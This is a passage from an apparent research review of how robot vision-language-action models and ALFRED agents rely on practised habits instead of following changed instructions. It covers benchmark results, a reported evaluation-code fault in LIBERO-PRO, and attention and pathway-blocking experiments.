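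The results also help explain why π0 did so badly without an instruction. On LIBERO-Long, π0 completed 15.6% of its usual tasks with a blank instruction, but it completed the usual task in 63.1% of CF-Long trials, where the instruction asked for something else. On LIBERO-Object, the figures were 26.8% and 45.0%. A wrong instruction therefore interferes with the usual task less than a blank one does, which is further evidence that the blank instruction disrupts π0's movements. Alternatively, the new instructions may share enough words with the old ones to trigger the usual task.

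Some of the failures come from a lack of skill. On average, π0.5 touched the new object in 30.8% of trials and completed the new task in 13.2%, so fewer than half the contacts led to success. It touched the old object in 65.6% of trials and completed the old task in 60.9%, so more than nine in ten contacts led to success. The robot was plainly clumsier with objects it had not practised on in that scene, but a lack of skill does not explain why it touched the old object twice as often as the new one.

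The strength of the habit also varies across tests and models, which a single average for "language following" would hide. π0 touched the new object in 70.9% of CF-Spatial trials but only 6.0% of CF-Object trials. X-VLA, a smaller model, completed 47.6% of the new tasks in CF-Long and reverted to the old one in only 9.1% of trials, but in CF-Object it completed no new tasks and did the old one half the time.

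### Where the gripper goes, and what happens when the usual object is gone

The grasp maps for π0.5 show that the new instruction had some influence. The grasps split into two groups, one around the object in the instruction and one around the usual object. A policy that ignored the text completely would have produced the same map under either instruction.

The researchers then removed the usual object from the CF-Spatial scenes and gave the same new instructions. Average success doubled from 20% to 40%:

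| Model | New object touched, usual object present → removed | New task completed, usual object present → removed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 → 31.9 | 1.1 → 14.4 |
| π0 | 70.9 → 92.7 | 34.4 → 51.1 |
| π0.5 | 39.3 → 68.5 | 24.4 → 54.4 |

π0.5 could thus carry out at least 54% of the requests, and it failed more than half of those when the usual object was in view. This is good evidence that much of the failure comes from selection and not from skill. Removing an object also leaves the arm more room and the camera less clutter, though, and the researchers do not report a control in which they removed some other object instead. OpenVLA-OFT still touched the right object in fewer than a third of trials, so the sight of the usual object can't be the only thing that draws it away.

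The same researchers tested π0.5 on a real robot. In each scene they trained it with 20 demonstrations of one task and, in most cases, a single demonstration of each alternative, then ran ten trials per instruction. With three drink cans on the table and Coke as the usual target, the robot went for the Fanta in nine of ten trials when asked for it. With three identical cups and the middle one as the usual target, it took the middle cup in eight of ten trials when asked for the left one, and in seven when asked for the right one. It could evidently tell drinks apart by name but mostly disregarded the words for position. Skill also affected the results. When asked for a can of Pringles, the robot went for it eight times but succeeded only twice.

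In one scene, the usual task was to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When the researchers reversed the order in the instruction, the robot often still started with the apple. When they asked for the apple alone, it frequently added the banana too. ALFRED agents made the opposite error, stopping at the usual last step when the instruction went further. In both cases, the practised sequence seems to have determined where the task ended.

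### The fault in LIBERO-PRO

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) seemed to provide even stronger evidence in *LIBERO-PRO*. Their benchmark changes one aspect of a LIBERO task at a time, such as an object's appearance, the objects' positions, the wording of the instruction or the task itself. They reported that the performance of models that succeed in over 90% of ordinary LIBERO trials nearly collapses after small changes to the task, and concluded that the models recall memorised movements without understanding what they are doing.

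The scores for changed tasks and changed wording came from faulty code. Each LIBERO task has a definition file containing the instruction and the condition for success. LIBERO-PRO creates a new task by writing a new instruction and condition into this file. But Chen and colleagues found in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that the released evaluation code took the instruction from the file's name, which still contained the old wording. A policy might therefore be told to put the bowl on the cabinet while the simulator checked whether the plate was there.

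A robot that followed the instruction perfectly would put the bowl on the cabinet and score zero, and so would a robot that always did the usual task. The original scores for changed tasks therefore can't show whether a robot followed the instruction or repeated the usual task, and a score of zero is not evidence of memorisation.

According to Chen and colleagues, the maintainers have acknowledged the fault in the project's repository and recommended reading the instruction from inside the file. Zhou and colleagues' paper doesn't mention the fault. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, also warn that scores on the benchmark's public leaderboard depend on which instruction the policy received. They contrast π0.5's leaderboard average of 1% on changed tasks with 26% in a re-evaluation that used the new instructions. Chen and colleagues' results for π0.5 also average 26%, so this may be the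 same re-evaluation and not a second confirmation.

The fault also undermines the wording test, because the policies received the original sentence instead of the paraphrase. The test repeated the ordinary one, so its stable scores do not show whether the models understand paraphrases. Zhou and colleagues interpreted the scores as a sign of overfitting, and the project's LIBERO-PRO web page lists as a finding that the models do not know what an instruction is. Neither conclusion follows from a test in which the instruction never changed.

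Other results still hold. In Chen and colleagues' evaluation, π0.5 succeeds in only 9% to 47% of trials, depending on the suite, when two objects swap positions and the instruction stays the same. Zhou and colleagues also saw a robot reach for a bottle of salad dressing after they had removed it from the table.

Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and saw nearly the same movement as before, but they do not say whether the strings went directly to the model or through the faulty code. If they went directly to the model, the result supports the other evidence that some policies fall back on the scene's usual task. If they went through the faulty code, the model received its normal instruction, so its movement would not be expected to change.

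### The corrected scores

Chen and colleagues reran the tests with the right instructions, using 500 trials for each combination of model, suite and test. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Suite | π0.5: original | π0.5: reworded | π0.5: new task | GR00T N1.7: original | GR00T N1.7: reworded | GR00T N1.7: new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 53.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 | 51.4 |
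| Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 11.0 | 95.6 | 97.6 | 9.0 |
| Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 21.2 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 10.0 |
| Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 17.0 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 10.2 |

Both models perform well on LIBERO-PRO's paraphrases. The faulty test had pointed to the same conclusion, but its results weren't good evidence for it. Both models still do badly on new tasks, though their success rates are well above zero and reach about half on LIBERO-Spatial.

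To check the correction, Chen and colleagues wrote a scripted oracle, a program that reads the target object from the instruction the policy receives, looks up the object's true position in the simulator, and picks it up and places it. The oracle completed 90 of 100 new tasks on the Object suite, where π0.5 completed 11%. The new instructions therefore reach the policy, and the arm can physically carry out most of the tasks. This result doesn't cover the other three suites. The oracle also never has to find an object in an image, so its success doesn't show that π0.5 has the necessary skill.

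The models that scored about 10% may not have followed any new instruction. Each suite has ten tasks, so a model would score 10% if its usual movement always satisfied the new success condition in one task and never in the other nine. Results for individual tasks would show whether this happened.

The same kind of oracle would be useful in the other benchmarks, because a robot that never receives the new instruction repeats the old task, just like one that ignores it. In LIBERO-CF, π0 and π0.5 completed new tasks often enough that the new text must have reached them. OpenVLA-OFT almost never completed them, so its scores alone can't rule out that the new text failed to reach it.

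### Reacting to words without following them

In LIBERO-Goal, the robot has practised all ten tasks in the same scene. Researchers can therefore start an episode for one task and give the instruction for another, knowing that the robot has practised both. When Ide and colleagues did this, both SmolVLA models performed the instructed task, which shows that they use their instructions. However, in a separate test on LIBERO-Object, adding two irrelevant words to the usual instruction lowered both models' success, in one case by 76 points.

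OpenVLA-OFT shows a similar contrast. In *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), it kept about 65% of its usual success with paraphrases, with ambiguous requests and with typing errors, but only 0.4% when competing content was added to the instruction. Most LIBERO tasks can be done almost without text, so the model would have lost far less if it had only chosen the wrong task in ambiguous scenes. The extra text must have disrupted its movement even in scenes where it barely needs an instruction.

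The collapse occurred even at the mildest setting, but in only two of the seven models in the study. The researchers suggest examining how the models format their instructions, among other possible causes. The effect seems to depend on the kind of text, because Fei and colleagues also added irrelevant context in some of their rewordings, and OpenVLA-OFT handled these much better on average. "Ignores language" describes a model that repeats the old task when the instruction names another object, but the same model can also fail at the old task when the instruction contains a distraction.

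Another way to rule out lack of skill as an explanation is to give the robot a request that it shouldn't or can't carry out. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) gives policies in LIBERO-Goal scenes neutral sentences, requests that involve an absent object, and requests for impossible actions. Standing still takes no dexterity, so if a robot completes one of its usual tasks instead, lack of practice can't explain the error.

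Counts of how often a robot repeats the old task also miss some failures, because the robot may fall back on another task from its training. Chen and colleagues, who corrected LIBERO-PRO, labelled 381 recordings of π0.5 after changes to the instruction or the scene. The robot did the original task, or something close to it, in 200 of them. It met the changed requirement, or came close, in 101, and did another task from its training in 59. In most of the rest, it did nothing coherent. A second person labelled 117 of the recordings and agreed in 91% of cases on whether the robot had fallen back on a familiar behaviour.

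On LIBERO-Goal, the robot repeated the original task in 55 of 120 recordings and did another familiar task in 44. In those 44, the robot was carrying out a memorised task, but the changed instruction had apparently led it to the wrong one. A score like LIBERO-CF's that checks only for the scene's original task would count these recordings as neither the original task nor the new one.

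## Experiments that trace which input selects the movement

A robot that reaches for the soup when the user asks for the butter may have recognised the scene and started its usual task, or it may have responded to the word "butter" by going to where the butter was in training. The two errors can look identical on video. To tell them apart, researchers have measured which words and pixels a network uses, arranged scenes in which each shortcut leads to a different place, and altered the network's internal signals while the robot moves.

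### Attention to the current step in ALFRED

*Are you doing what I say?* (Chiang, Yeh and colleagues, 2021) examined whether an ALFRED agent focuses on the instruction for the step it is carrying out. ALFRED's demonstrations record which step-by-step instruction the expert was following at each moment, so the agent's focus can be compared with the correct instruction.

Seq2Seq and MOCA assign a weight, called attention, to every word of the instructions before they choose an action. Let αₜⱼₖ be the attention at time t to word k of instruction j. The instruction the agent concentrates on is the one that contains the word with the largest weight:

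m(t) = argmaxⱼ maxₖ αₜⱼₖ

If c(t) is the instruction the expert was following at time t, the boundary adherence score over T time steps is

B = (1/T) Σₜ 1[m(t) = c(t)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. (The formula in the paper counts words instead of time steps, apparently by mistake.) A second version of the score replaces attention with a gradient, which measures how much the loss for the current action would change if a word's internal representation changed slightly.

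| Agent | Seen rooms: attention | Seen rooms: gradient | Unseen rooms: attention | Unseen rooms: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Seq2Seq | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| MOCA | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

MOCA completed 19.2% of validation tasks in seen rooms, about five times Seq2Seq's 3.7%, even though it attended to the right instruction less often. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the attention score may be only weakly related to final results. MOCA uses a separately trained network to outline objects, which may matter more for success than where it directs its attention.

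An agent can score high without obeying its instructions. In ALFRED, the instructions always appear in the order the expert carried them out, so an agent that shifts its attention from the first instruction to the last at the usual pace would score well even if it were following a habitual order of steps. A low score is also hard to interpret, because an agent that reads "put it in the sink" may need the previous instruction to know what "it" is.

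Attention and gradients can also disagree. Chiang and colleagues used what they call a program counter to force MOCA's attention onto the correct instruction. In seen rooms, the attention score rose to 0.99, but the gradient score rose only to 0.74. They suggest that the text encoder had already mixed information from neighbouring instructions into each word. The word with the most attention may therefore carry information from elsewhere in the text.

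### What the robot does when habit and request conflict

Most of the 381 labelled recordings of π0.5 contain a conflict between habit and instruction, unlike the demonstrations behind the boundary adherence score. Chen and colleagues class 69% of the recordings as "retrieval-like", meaning that the robot repeated the original task, did another familiar one, or combined parts of several. They class 27% as correct or nearly correct and 4% as incoherent.

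For the recordings that two people labelled, their agreement (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance) was 0.78 on whether the behaviour was retrieval-like and 0.61 on the seven detailed labels. The broad division is therefore more reliable than the detailed labels.

The 69% also depends on which changes the researchers made, so it is not a general rate of retrieval-like behaviour for π0.5. The robot adjusted in 25 of 30 recordings when they shifted the target by 10 centimetres, but it carried out the old placement in all 30 when they gave a new destination in LIBERO-Spatial. Excluding the small shifts and the reworded descriptions of an object's location, where the familiar behaviour can still be correct, raises the retrieval-like share to 87% of 291 recordings.

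In nine of the recordings, the researchers kept the instruction the same but put a different object in the target's usual place and then moved that object 10 centimetres. Each time, the robot followed the wrong object to its new position. A robot replaying fixed coordinates would have missed it, so vision was guiding the hand, though it had not determined which object to pick up.

The same changes gave similar results for GR00T-N1.7, with 73% retrieval-like, 14% correct or nearly so, and 13% incoherent. Chen and colleagues point out that "retrieval-like" describes what a movement resembles, not what caused it. A person watching the video can't tell whether the scene or the instruction triggered the old behaviour.

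### Scenes in which each shortcut leads somewhere else

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues tested six models on LIBERO-Object and recorded where the gripper first closed. Besides OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA, π0 and π0.5, they included TurboVLA, a small model built for speed, and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that generates movements one token at a time.

One test swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five models closed the gripper at the requested object's original position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

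Such a swap can't separate the two shortcuts, so the researchers also moved an object and changed the request at the same time. Suppose the usual target in a scene is the soup, at place A. The user asks for the orange juice, which was at place B in the demonstrations of that request but is at place C in this scene. A robot that follows the scene goes to A. A robot that associates the words "orange juice" with a location goes to B, where there may now be something else. Only a robot that finds the juice in the image goes to C. Zhang and colleagues chose five scenes in which these three places differ.

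| Model | Episodes | Place of the scene's usual task | Usual place of the requested object | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA take the scene shortcut every time. π0 and π0-FAST almost always take the instruction shortcut, in which the request triggers movement to a remembered place. Measured only by success rate, all six models would look like nearly equal failures, since together they reached the requested object in 2 of 1,000 episodes.

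The results fit the earlier experiments that deleted the instruction. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT lost almost none of its successes without the instruction, while π0 lost nearly three quarters. It would explain this difference if OpenVLA-OFT follows the scene and π0 uses the instruction to look up a place.

These models still use vision to correct small errors. In LIBERO-Goal scenes, Zhang and colleagues moved objects to new positions and left their old places empty. π0 reached 42.5% of the objects moved less than 20 centimetres and none of those moved further. π0.5 reached all of the objects moved less than 20 centimetres, 55% of those moved 20 to 30 centimetres and 24% of those moved more than 30. Success after a small displacement is therefore weak evidence that the robot located the object by its name.

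### Words that trigger a direction

An instruction can also trigger a direction of movement instead of a place. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this with a coffee-making task that offers two objects. The instruction identifies the target either by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). In training, "red" always went with a downward movement. The test recombined layouts and instructions so that the red object was at the top. All the positions were familiar, so training had already covered the movements the arm needed.

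| Model | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

A policy that ignored the colour word would make the same choice for "red" and "blue", so if it always grasped something, its two scores would add up to about 100%. GR00T-N1.6's scores add up to 10%, because it moved down for "red" even when the red object was at the top. The colour word clearly affected its movements, but in the wrong way. The perfect scores for "top" and "bottom" don't show that it linked words to objects either, since a policy could move up for "top" and down for "bottom" without using the image.

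Being-H0.5 usually took the upper object whatever the instruction said, though its scores suggest that the words had some effect. π0.5 did little better than guessing and often stopped early. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that the word and the image pushed the predicted movement in opposite directions and cancelled out.

A picture can trigger the wrong step in the same way. In another task from the paper, every demonstration began with two burgers on the table, and the expert packed one before the fries. The fries therefore always came next when one burger remained. When an episode started with just one burger, the models skipped it and reached for the fries.

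### Replacing the model's internal state

The experiments described so far change the images or instructions the robot receives. Chen and colleagues also examined the internal state of π0.5. Its vision-language model processes the images and the instruction and stores the result, which the action expert uses whenever it plans a movement.

One experiment used 45 LIBERO-Goal recordings in which a changed instruction had led π0.5 to do another task from its training. For each recording, the stored state for the changed instruction was compared with the states that the ten training instructions would have produced with the same image. In 34 of the 45 cases, the most similar state belonged to the task the robot had done. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 cases. This is the expected result if π0.5 uses the instruction to look up a learned task.

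Information can be present in a network without affecting what the robot does. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026), simple classifiers could predict an object's weight from the internal activity of seven pretrained models at better than chance. Yet when Xu made objects in LIBERO heavier and indicated this in the text or the image, most of the models lifted them as before. Three changed their lifting, but in response to the new wording or appearance rather than the weight.

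While π0.5 carried out one LIBERO-Object task, Chen and colleagues replaced its stored state at every planning step with the state from the start of another task. They tested all 50 task pairs in which the other task's target was also in the scene, with four runs per pair. The arm ended nearer the other task's target in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of the 200 control runs that kept the original state. The same kind of swap in GR00T-N1.7 redirected the arm in 121 of 200 runs.

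The stored state therefore helps determine where the arm goes. The experiment can't show whether the instruction redirected the arm, because the new state contained another scene's image as well as another instruction. The state also stayed fixed as the arm moved, so the robot was acting on an outdated image. This may be why π0.5 completed neither task in any of the 200 runs. The results varied mainly between pairs, with all four runs going towards the new target in 25 pairs and none in 21, so the effective sample size is closer to 50 than to 200.

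Two smaller tests kept the picture the same and changed only the instruction's contribution. In the 45 recordings from LIBERO-Goal, swapping in the state for a different instruction shifted the predicted movement towards the expert's movement for that instruction. The average cosine similarity was 0.44, compared with 0.18 for the other tasks' movements (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). In images recorded on a real robot, changing the instruction alone altered the predicted target in about three quarters of 48 pairs, and changing the visual content alone did so in about a fifth. These tests isolate the effect of language better than the full swap does, but they measure only predictions, since the robot never carried out the movements.

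### Cutting the routes from words to movement

Zhang and colleagues asked whether π0.5 fails to locate a moved object or locates it and goes elsewhere. They measured the attention from the object's name to each part of the image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, π0.5's attention from the name to the object averaged 6.4 times its average over the image. In the four other models they measured, this ratio was between 0.8 and 1.5. The difference between π0.5 and π0 existed before either model trained on LIBERO.

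π0.5 paid more attention to the right object in the scenes with a changed request, too. The requested object received 4.5 times the average, and the object standing in its usual place received 2.3 times. The gripper nevertheless closed on the requested object in only 2 of 200 episodes.

An instruction can influence π0.5's movements by two routes. Its words can change how the network represents the image, and the action expert then draws on the image. The action expert can also draw on the words directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route by setting the relevant attention to zero throughout the network, leaving the picture and the sentence unchanged. They used scenes in which the requested object had changed places with another. The table gives the number of episodes out of 200:

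| Route blocked | Gripper closes on the moved object | Gripper closes at its usual place | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Words to image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Words directly to movement | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The first column excludes two of the five tasks because their objects had moved to places familiar from other demonstrations, where the gripper might have closed by repeating a learned movement. Excluding these tasks lowers the baseline from about 42 to 29 and means that completed tasks can outnumber counted reaches.

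Blocking the route through the image removed all 29 of π0.5's reaches to the moved object, so the model does use the object's position in the image. Blocking the direct route more than doubled those reaches. The same instruction therefore directs the arm towards the moved object through the image and towards the object's old place through the direct route. When the object was where it had been in training, π0.5 reached it in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked, so an ordinary test would not reveal this conflict.

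In a further test, Zhang and colleagues gave the direct route an instruction for a different object in scenes where the task was to pick up the orange juice. The gripper closed at that object's usual place in 16 of 50 episodes, compared with none when the direct route carried the original instruction or no instruction. In a second task, with the soup, the substituted instruction weakened the pull towards the soup's usual place, as removing the text did, but did not draw the arm to the usual place of the object it named. With only two tasks, it is hard to say how general the effect is.

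π0 behaved differently. Blocking the direct route left it closing the gripper at the usual place in 198 of 200 episodes. Since the name of an object doesn't draw π0's attention to that object in the image, there may be little for the direct route to override. π0 and π0.5 make the same error in most episodes but seem to make it for different reasons.

The cuts don't cleanly separate language from vision, because the representations of the words already contain information from the image by the time the action expert uses them. Even with the direct route removed, the arm still went to the old place in 61 episodes. Zhang and colleagues ran all these tests in simulation, and only on π0 and π0.5. They then used the difference between the routes in a correction called Pathway-Separated Guidance.

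### What happens when a cut breaks something else

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, made similar cuts while π0.5 performed its ordinary LIBERO tasks. These are the success rates in percent, over 200 episodes per suite:

| What they blocked in π0.5 | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Exchange between image and text | 77.0 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
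| Direct use of text by the action expert | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 39.0 |
| Both | 70.5 | 46.0 | 10.5 | 71.5 |

The LIBERO-Goal results suggest that language plays a larger role in π0.5 than the researchers conclude. They argue that the model relies mainly on a visual route, which limits the role of language. But without direct access to the text, the model still chose correctly among ten tasks in the same scene, so the instruction must have reached the movement through the image representations. When the researchers blocked the exchange between the text and image representations, success fell to about 10%, which a policy can achieve without any instruction.

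In the results for Long, blocking the exchange between image and text reduced success to zero, but also removing the text from the action expert raised it to 71.5%. The model could evidently do most of these tasks without language, so the first result doesn't show that the exchange is indispensable. Text that had never combined with the image seems to have disrupted the movement. Shi and colleagues warn against equating failures caused by blocking a pathway with those that occur naturally.

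Blocking both routes, as in the last row, removes the influence of language in a different way from blanking the instruction. Yet three of the four success rates are within three points of those π0.5 reached with an empty instruction in *When Vision Overrides Language*, and the one on Object is about eleven points lower. This similarity makes it less likely that π0.5's losses in that paper came from an empty sentence being an unusual input.

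The original OpenVLA depends on its text in another way. It completed no tasks in any suite when its action tokens couldn't draw on the prompt. Comparing it with π0.5 gives another reason for caution about attention, because the model whose attention looked better was less successful, as with Seq2Seq and MOCA. On LIBERO-Long, the part of the image that OpenVLA's action tokens attended to most was on the robot or a relevant object 96% of the time, compared with 63% for π0.5, but OpenVLA completed 58% of the tasks and π0.5 completed 93.5%.

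### Ignoring the instruction and misusing it

Fei and colleagues concluded from their tests on LIBERO that most models ignore language, whereas Chen and colleagues argue that language triggers the wrong habit. Both can be right, but for different models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT went to the scene's usual place in every episode, and π0 never did.

However, some of the earlier evidence that π0 and π0.5 ignore language is ambiguous. According to Zhang and colleagues, every target in LIBERO-Object's demonstrations is at one of two places, and their measurements indicate that the soup and the butter share one of them. If the user asks for the butter in a soup scene and the robot delivers the soup, it may have ignored the request or gone to the butter's usual place and picked up what was there. LIBERO-CF would count either as completing the old task. This could explain why π0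 completed the old task in 45% of trials on LIBERO-CF's Object suite but never went to the scene's usual place when the alternatives were in different locations.

The same distinction explains several of the 10% scores on LIBERO-PRO. In Zhang and colleagues' results for the ten new tasks in the Object suite, π0 succeeded in 94% of trials with the alphabet soup and π0-FAST in 98%, but neither succeeded in any trial with the other nine objects. The soup was probably in its usual place in that scene, so the models could succeed by reaching for a remembered location. OpenVLA-OFT, which follows the scene, scored zero even with the soup.

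A single model can also make both errors. π0.5 went to the scene's usual place in 36 of 200 episodes and to the requested object's usual place in 157. With both routes from the instruction blocked, it still closed its gripper at one of the two familiar places in 160 of 200 episodes. It therefore has one habit that doesn't depend on the instruction and another that the instruction triggers. It also connects some names with their objects better than others. The words "alphabet soup" drew its attention to the soup more strongly than any other object's name did, but "BBQ sauce" did not stand out in this way for the sauce.

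The scene affects which error is possible. π0.5 often switched to another familiar task in LIBERO-Goal, where the picture can't identify a usual one.

This distinction affects how to fix the problem. A model like OpenVLA-OFT needs to start responding to its instruction in scenes where it currently doesn't. But making π0 respond more strongly to the word "butter" could send its arm more reliably to where the butter used to be.

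## Whether more demonstrations reduce the reliance on habit

If agents fall back on habit because they have seen too few examples, more demonstrations should help. On ALFRED-L, E.T.+Synth, the version of E.T. trained with extra computer-generated demonstrations, performed best on the added return walks. Akula and colleagues conclude that such data helps models "better utilize language". Whether the result supports this depends on what the extra demonstrations contained.

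### The extra demonstrations behind E.T.+Synth

Pashevich and colleagues generated 44,996 demonstrations with the same simulator and planning scripts that produced ALFRED. The original training set has 21,023 instructions for roughly 6,600 demonstrations, so the new set has about seven times as many distinct demonstrations.

Each of these demonstrations comes with the planner's list of subgoals instead of instructions written by people. The subgoals are codes, such as "Goto Bed" or "Put Apple Table". Each code specifies an action and a class of object, but not which of two apples to take or how to get to the bed.

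E.T.+Synth trains on both sets jointly. Every batch has four demonstrations with human text and four with codes. The same network processes both, but words and codes have separate input vectors. E.T.+Synth trains for the same number of batches as E.T., so longer training can't explain its gains, and it trains on each human instruction about half as often.

Akula and colleagues credit the improvement partly to "a larger number of visual scenes", but all the new demonstrations take place in the training rooms. The only differences from the original data that Pashevich and colleagues list are the labels, where the objects are and where the agent starts. They mention no new task types, and they used the same scripts that produced ALFRED's seven. The added demonstrations should therefore also end with the agent handling an object, never with a walk. If so, they add about 45,000 examples of the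 habit that the REV tests target.

### How much the labels contributed

Pashevich and colleagues trained several versions of E.T. to measure what the new data contributed. The table gives the percentage of validation tasks that each version completed when given human instructions. In language pretraining, the text encoder first learns to translate human instructions into subgoal codes, using only the original demonstrations.

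| Training | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations only | 33.8 | 3.2 |
| Language pretraining | 37.6 | 3.8 |
| Extra demonstrations labelled with the expert's images | 28.5 | 3.4 |
| Extra demonstrations labelled with machine-written sentences | 37.4 | 3.9 |
| Extra demonstrations labelled with subgoal codes | 38.5 | 5.4 |
| Language pretraining and extra demonstrations with codes | 46.6 | 7.3 |

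The three versions with extra demonstrations and no pretraining differ only in their labels. The version that received the expert's images in place of text got worse in seen rooms, which suggests that new object layouts alone are not enough to improve performance. This version completed 54.0% of seen tasks when the test also supplied images as instructions, so it had learned a lot from the demonstrations but couldn't apply it to human text.

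This supports part of Akula and colleagues' view, because E.T. evidently learned something from the codes that it could use with human instructions. However, these tests cover only ALFRED's usual tasks, so they don't show whether the agent can follow an unusual order of steps.

The benefit also levelled off quickly. Without language pretraining, 11,000 extra demonstrations raised success in seen rooms from 33.8% to 35.5%, and 22,000 raised it to 38.3%. Doubling that to 44,000 added only 0.2 percentage points in seen rooms and nothing in unseen rooms. A recurrent agent gained less than half as much as E.T. from the full set.

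Language pretraining needed no new demonstrations, yet on its own it helped almost as much in seen rooms as the extra data did. In one example, the instructions were to cool an egg in the fridge and then put it in the microwave. E.T. went to the microwave first without pretraining and to the fridge first with it. This single episode is weak evidence that an agent can get better at following the order of its instructions without seeing new behaviour.

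### What the ALFRED-L comparison can support

On REV-1, which adds one walk back at the end of a task, E.T. succeeds 2.6% of the time in seen rooms and E.T.+Synth succeeds 9.2% of the time. In unseen rooms, the rates are 0.5% and 2.3%. Part of the gain comes from E.T.+Synth completing the original tasks more often (44.7% against 31.5% in seen rooms).

REV-1 success in seen rooms still rises from about 8% to 21% of original success, but this doesn't show that E.T.+Synth follows the return instruction. Akula and colleagues attribute all the REV successes to episodes that happen to end near the return point, and no model succeeds at the stricter tolerance.

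Their explanation does not fully account for the two agents' scores. E.T.+Synth scores 9.2% on REV-1 in seen rooms. If an agent that stops after the original task passes only when the two end points are close together, at least 9.2% of these episodes must have close end points. If exactly 9.2% do, E.T.+Synth must complete the original task in every one of them. If more do, say 20%, E.T. should score about 6% at its usual success rate, but it scores 2.6%. Either E.T.+Synth is unusually good at these episodes, or the two agents tend to stand in different places when they finish.

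A third possibility is that E.T.+Synth sometimes sets off towards the return point and stops short, which would also produce a zero at the stricter tolerance. A control could test this by deleting the return instruction but still requiring the agent to finish near the return point. If E.T.+Synth still scored 9.2%, the instruction would have had no effect.

The number of independent successes is also small. If about half of the REV-1 episodes are in seen rooms, the difference between the agents is about 40 episodes. Because each demonstration has at least three instructions, those episodes could come from only a dozen or so demonstrations. In unseen rooms, HiTuT scores 2.0% without extra data, nearly the same as E.T.+Synth.

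E.T. can walk back to an earlier place under some conditions. Pashevich and colleagues show the agent heating an apple and carrying it back to a table it had visited before, where it still has to put the apple down. More demonstrations of the same seven tasks would give it more practice at such returns, but no examples of returning with nothing left to do.

The experiment that removed direction words also fits poorly with the claim about language. E.T. lost 35% of its successes in seen rooms, and E.T.+Synth lost 21%. Akula and colleagues treat a small loss after deletion as evidence that a model makes little use of language, so by that standard the extra data made E.T. less sensitive to language. They nevertheless describe E.T.+Synth as "relatively more sensitive" because of its REV scores.

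The subgoal codes offer a simpler explanation. Half of the training examples for E.T.+Synth contained no directions, so it was trained to find a sink from little more than the name. An instruction such as "Turn sink" would differ less from what it saw in training. This skill is useful, but it makes the agent less dependent on the details of its instructions.

The comparison therefore supports a narrower claim than Akula and colleagues make. The extra demonstrations, with their codes, made E.T. better at ALFRED's usual tasks in both familiar and new rooms. They also raised its REV scores, though it is unclear why.

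### More repetitions of the same tasks

E.T.+Synth changed the number of demonstrations, the object layouts and the labels together, but in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen and colleagues changed only the number of demonstrations. They trained π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original LIBERO demonstrations, or about 12, 25 and 50 per task, for 30,000 steps each. They kept the language model fixed and trained the vision encoder and the action expert. The table gives success rates in percent on ordinary tests and on the two counterfactual tests from LIBERO-PRO, with the corrected instructions.

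| Test | Share of the data | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 95.2 | 98.2 | 90.6 | 94.0 |
| Ordinary | 50% | 95.8 | 98.6 | 93.4 | 90.4 |
| Ordinary | 100% | 90.0 | 97.8 | 93.6 | 94.4 |
| Swapped positions | 25% | 53.6 | 39.6 | 36.0 | 14.4 |
| Swapped positions | 50% | 57.4 | 35.8 | 40.8 | 15.2 |
| Swapped positions | 100% | 55.4 | 23.8 | 40.2 | 15.2 |
| New task | 25% | 22.6 | 20.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
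| New task | 50% | 26.8 | 36.4 | 20.6 | 24.0 |
| New task | 100% | 21.2 | 16.6 | 19.4 | 15.0 |

Every counterfactual score is at least 34 points below the ordinary score for the same suite and amount of data. Using four times as many demonstrations brought no consistent improvement, as the theory predicts when the added demonstrations repeat the same reach.

The apparent decline on Object is less reliable, since each figure comes from a single training run. Three other runs on the full data, with larger batches, averaged 38.3% on Object's swapped positions, far above the 23.8% here. The sweep also covers a narrow range. A quarter of the data was enough for more than 90% success on ordinary tests, so the remaining demonstrations added little new information about those tasks. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a hundred times as many tasks.

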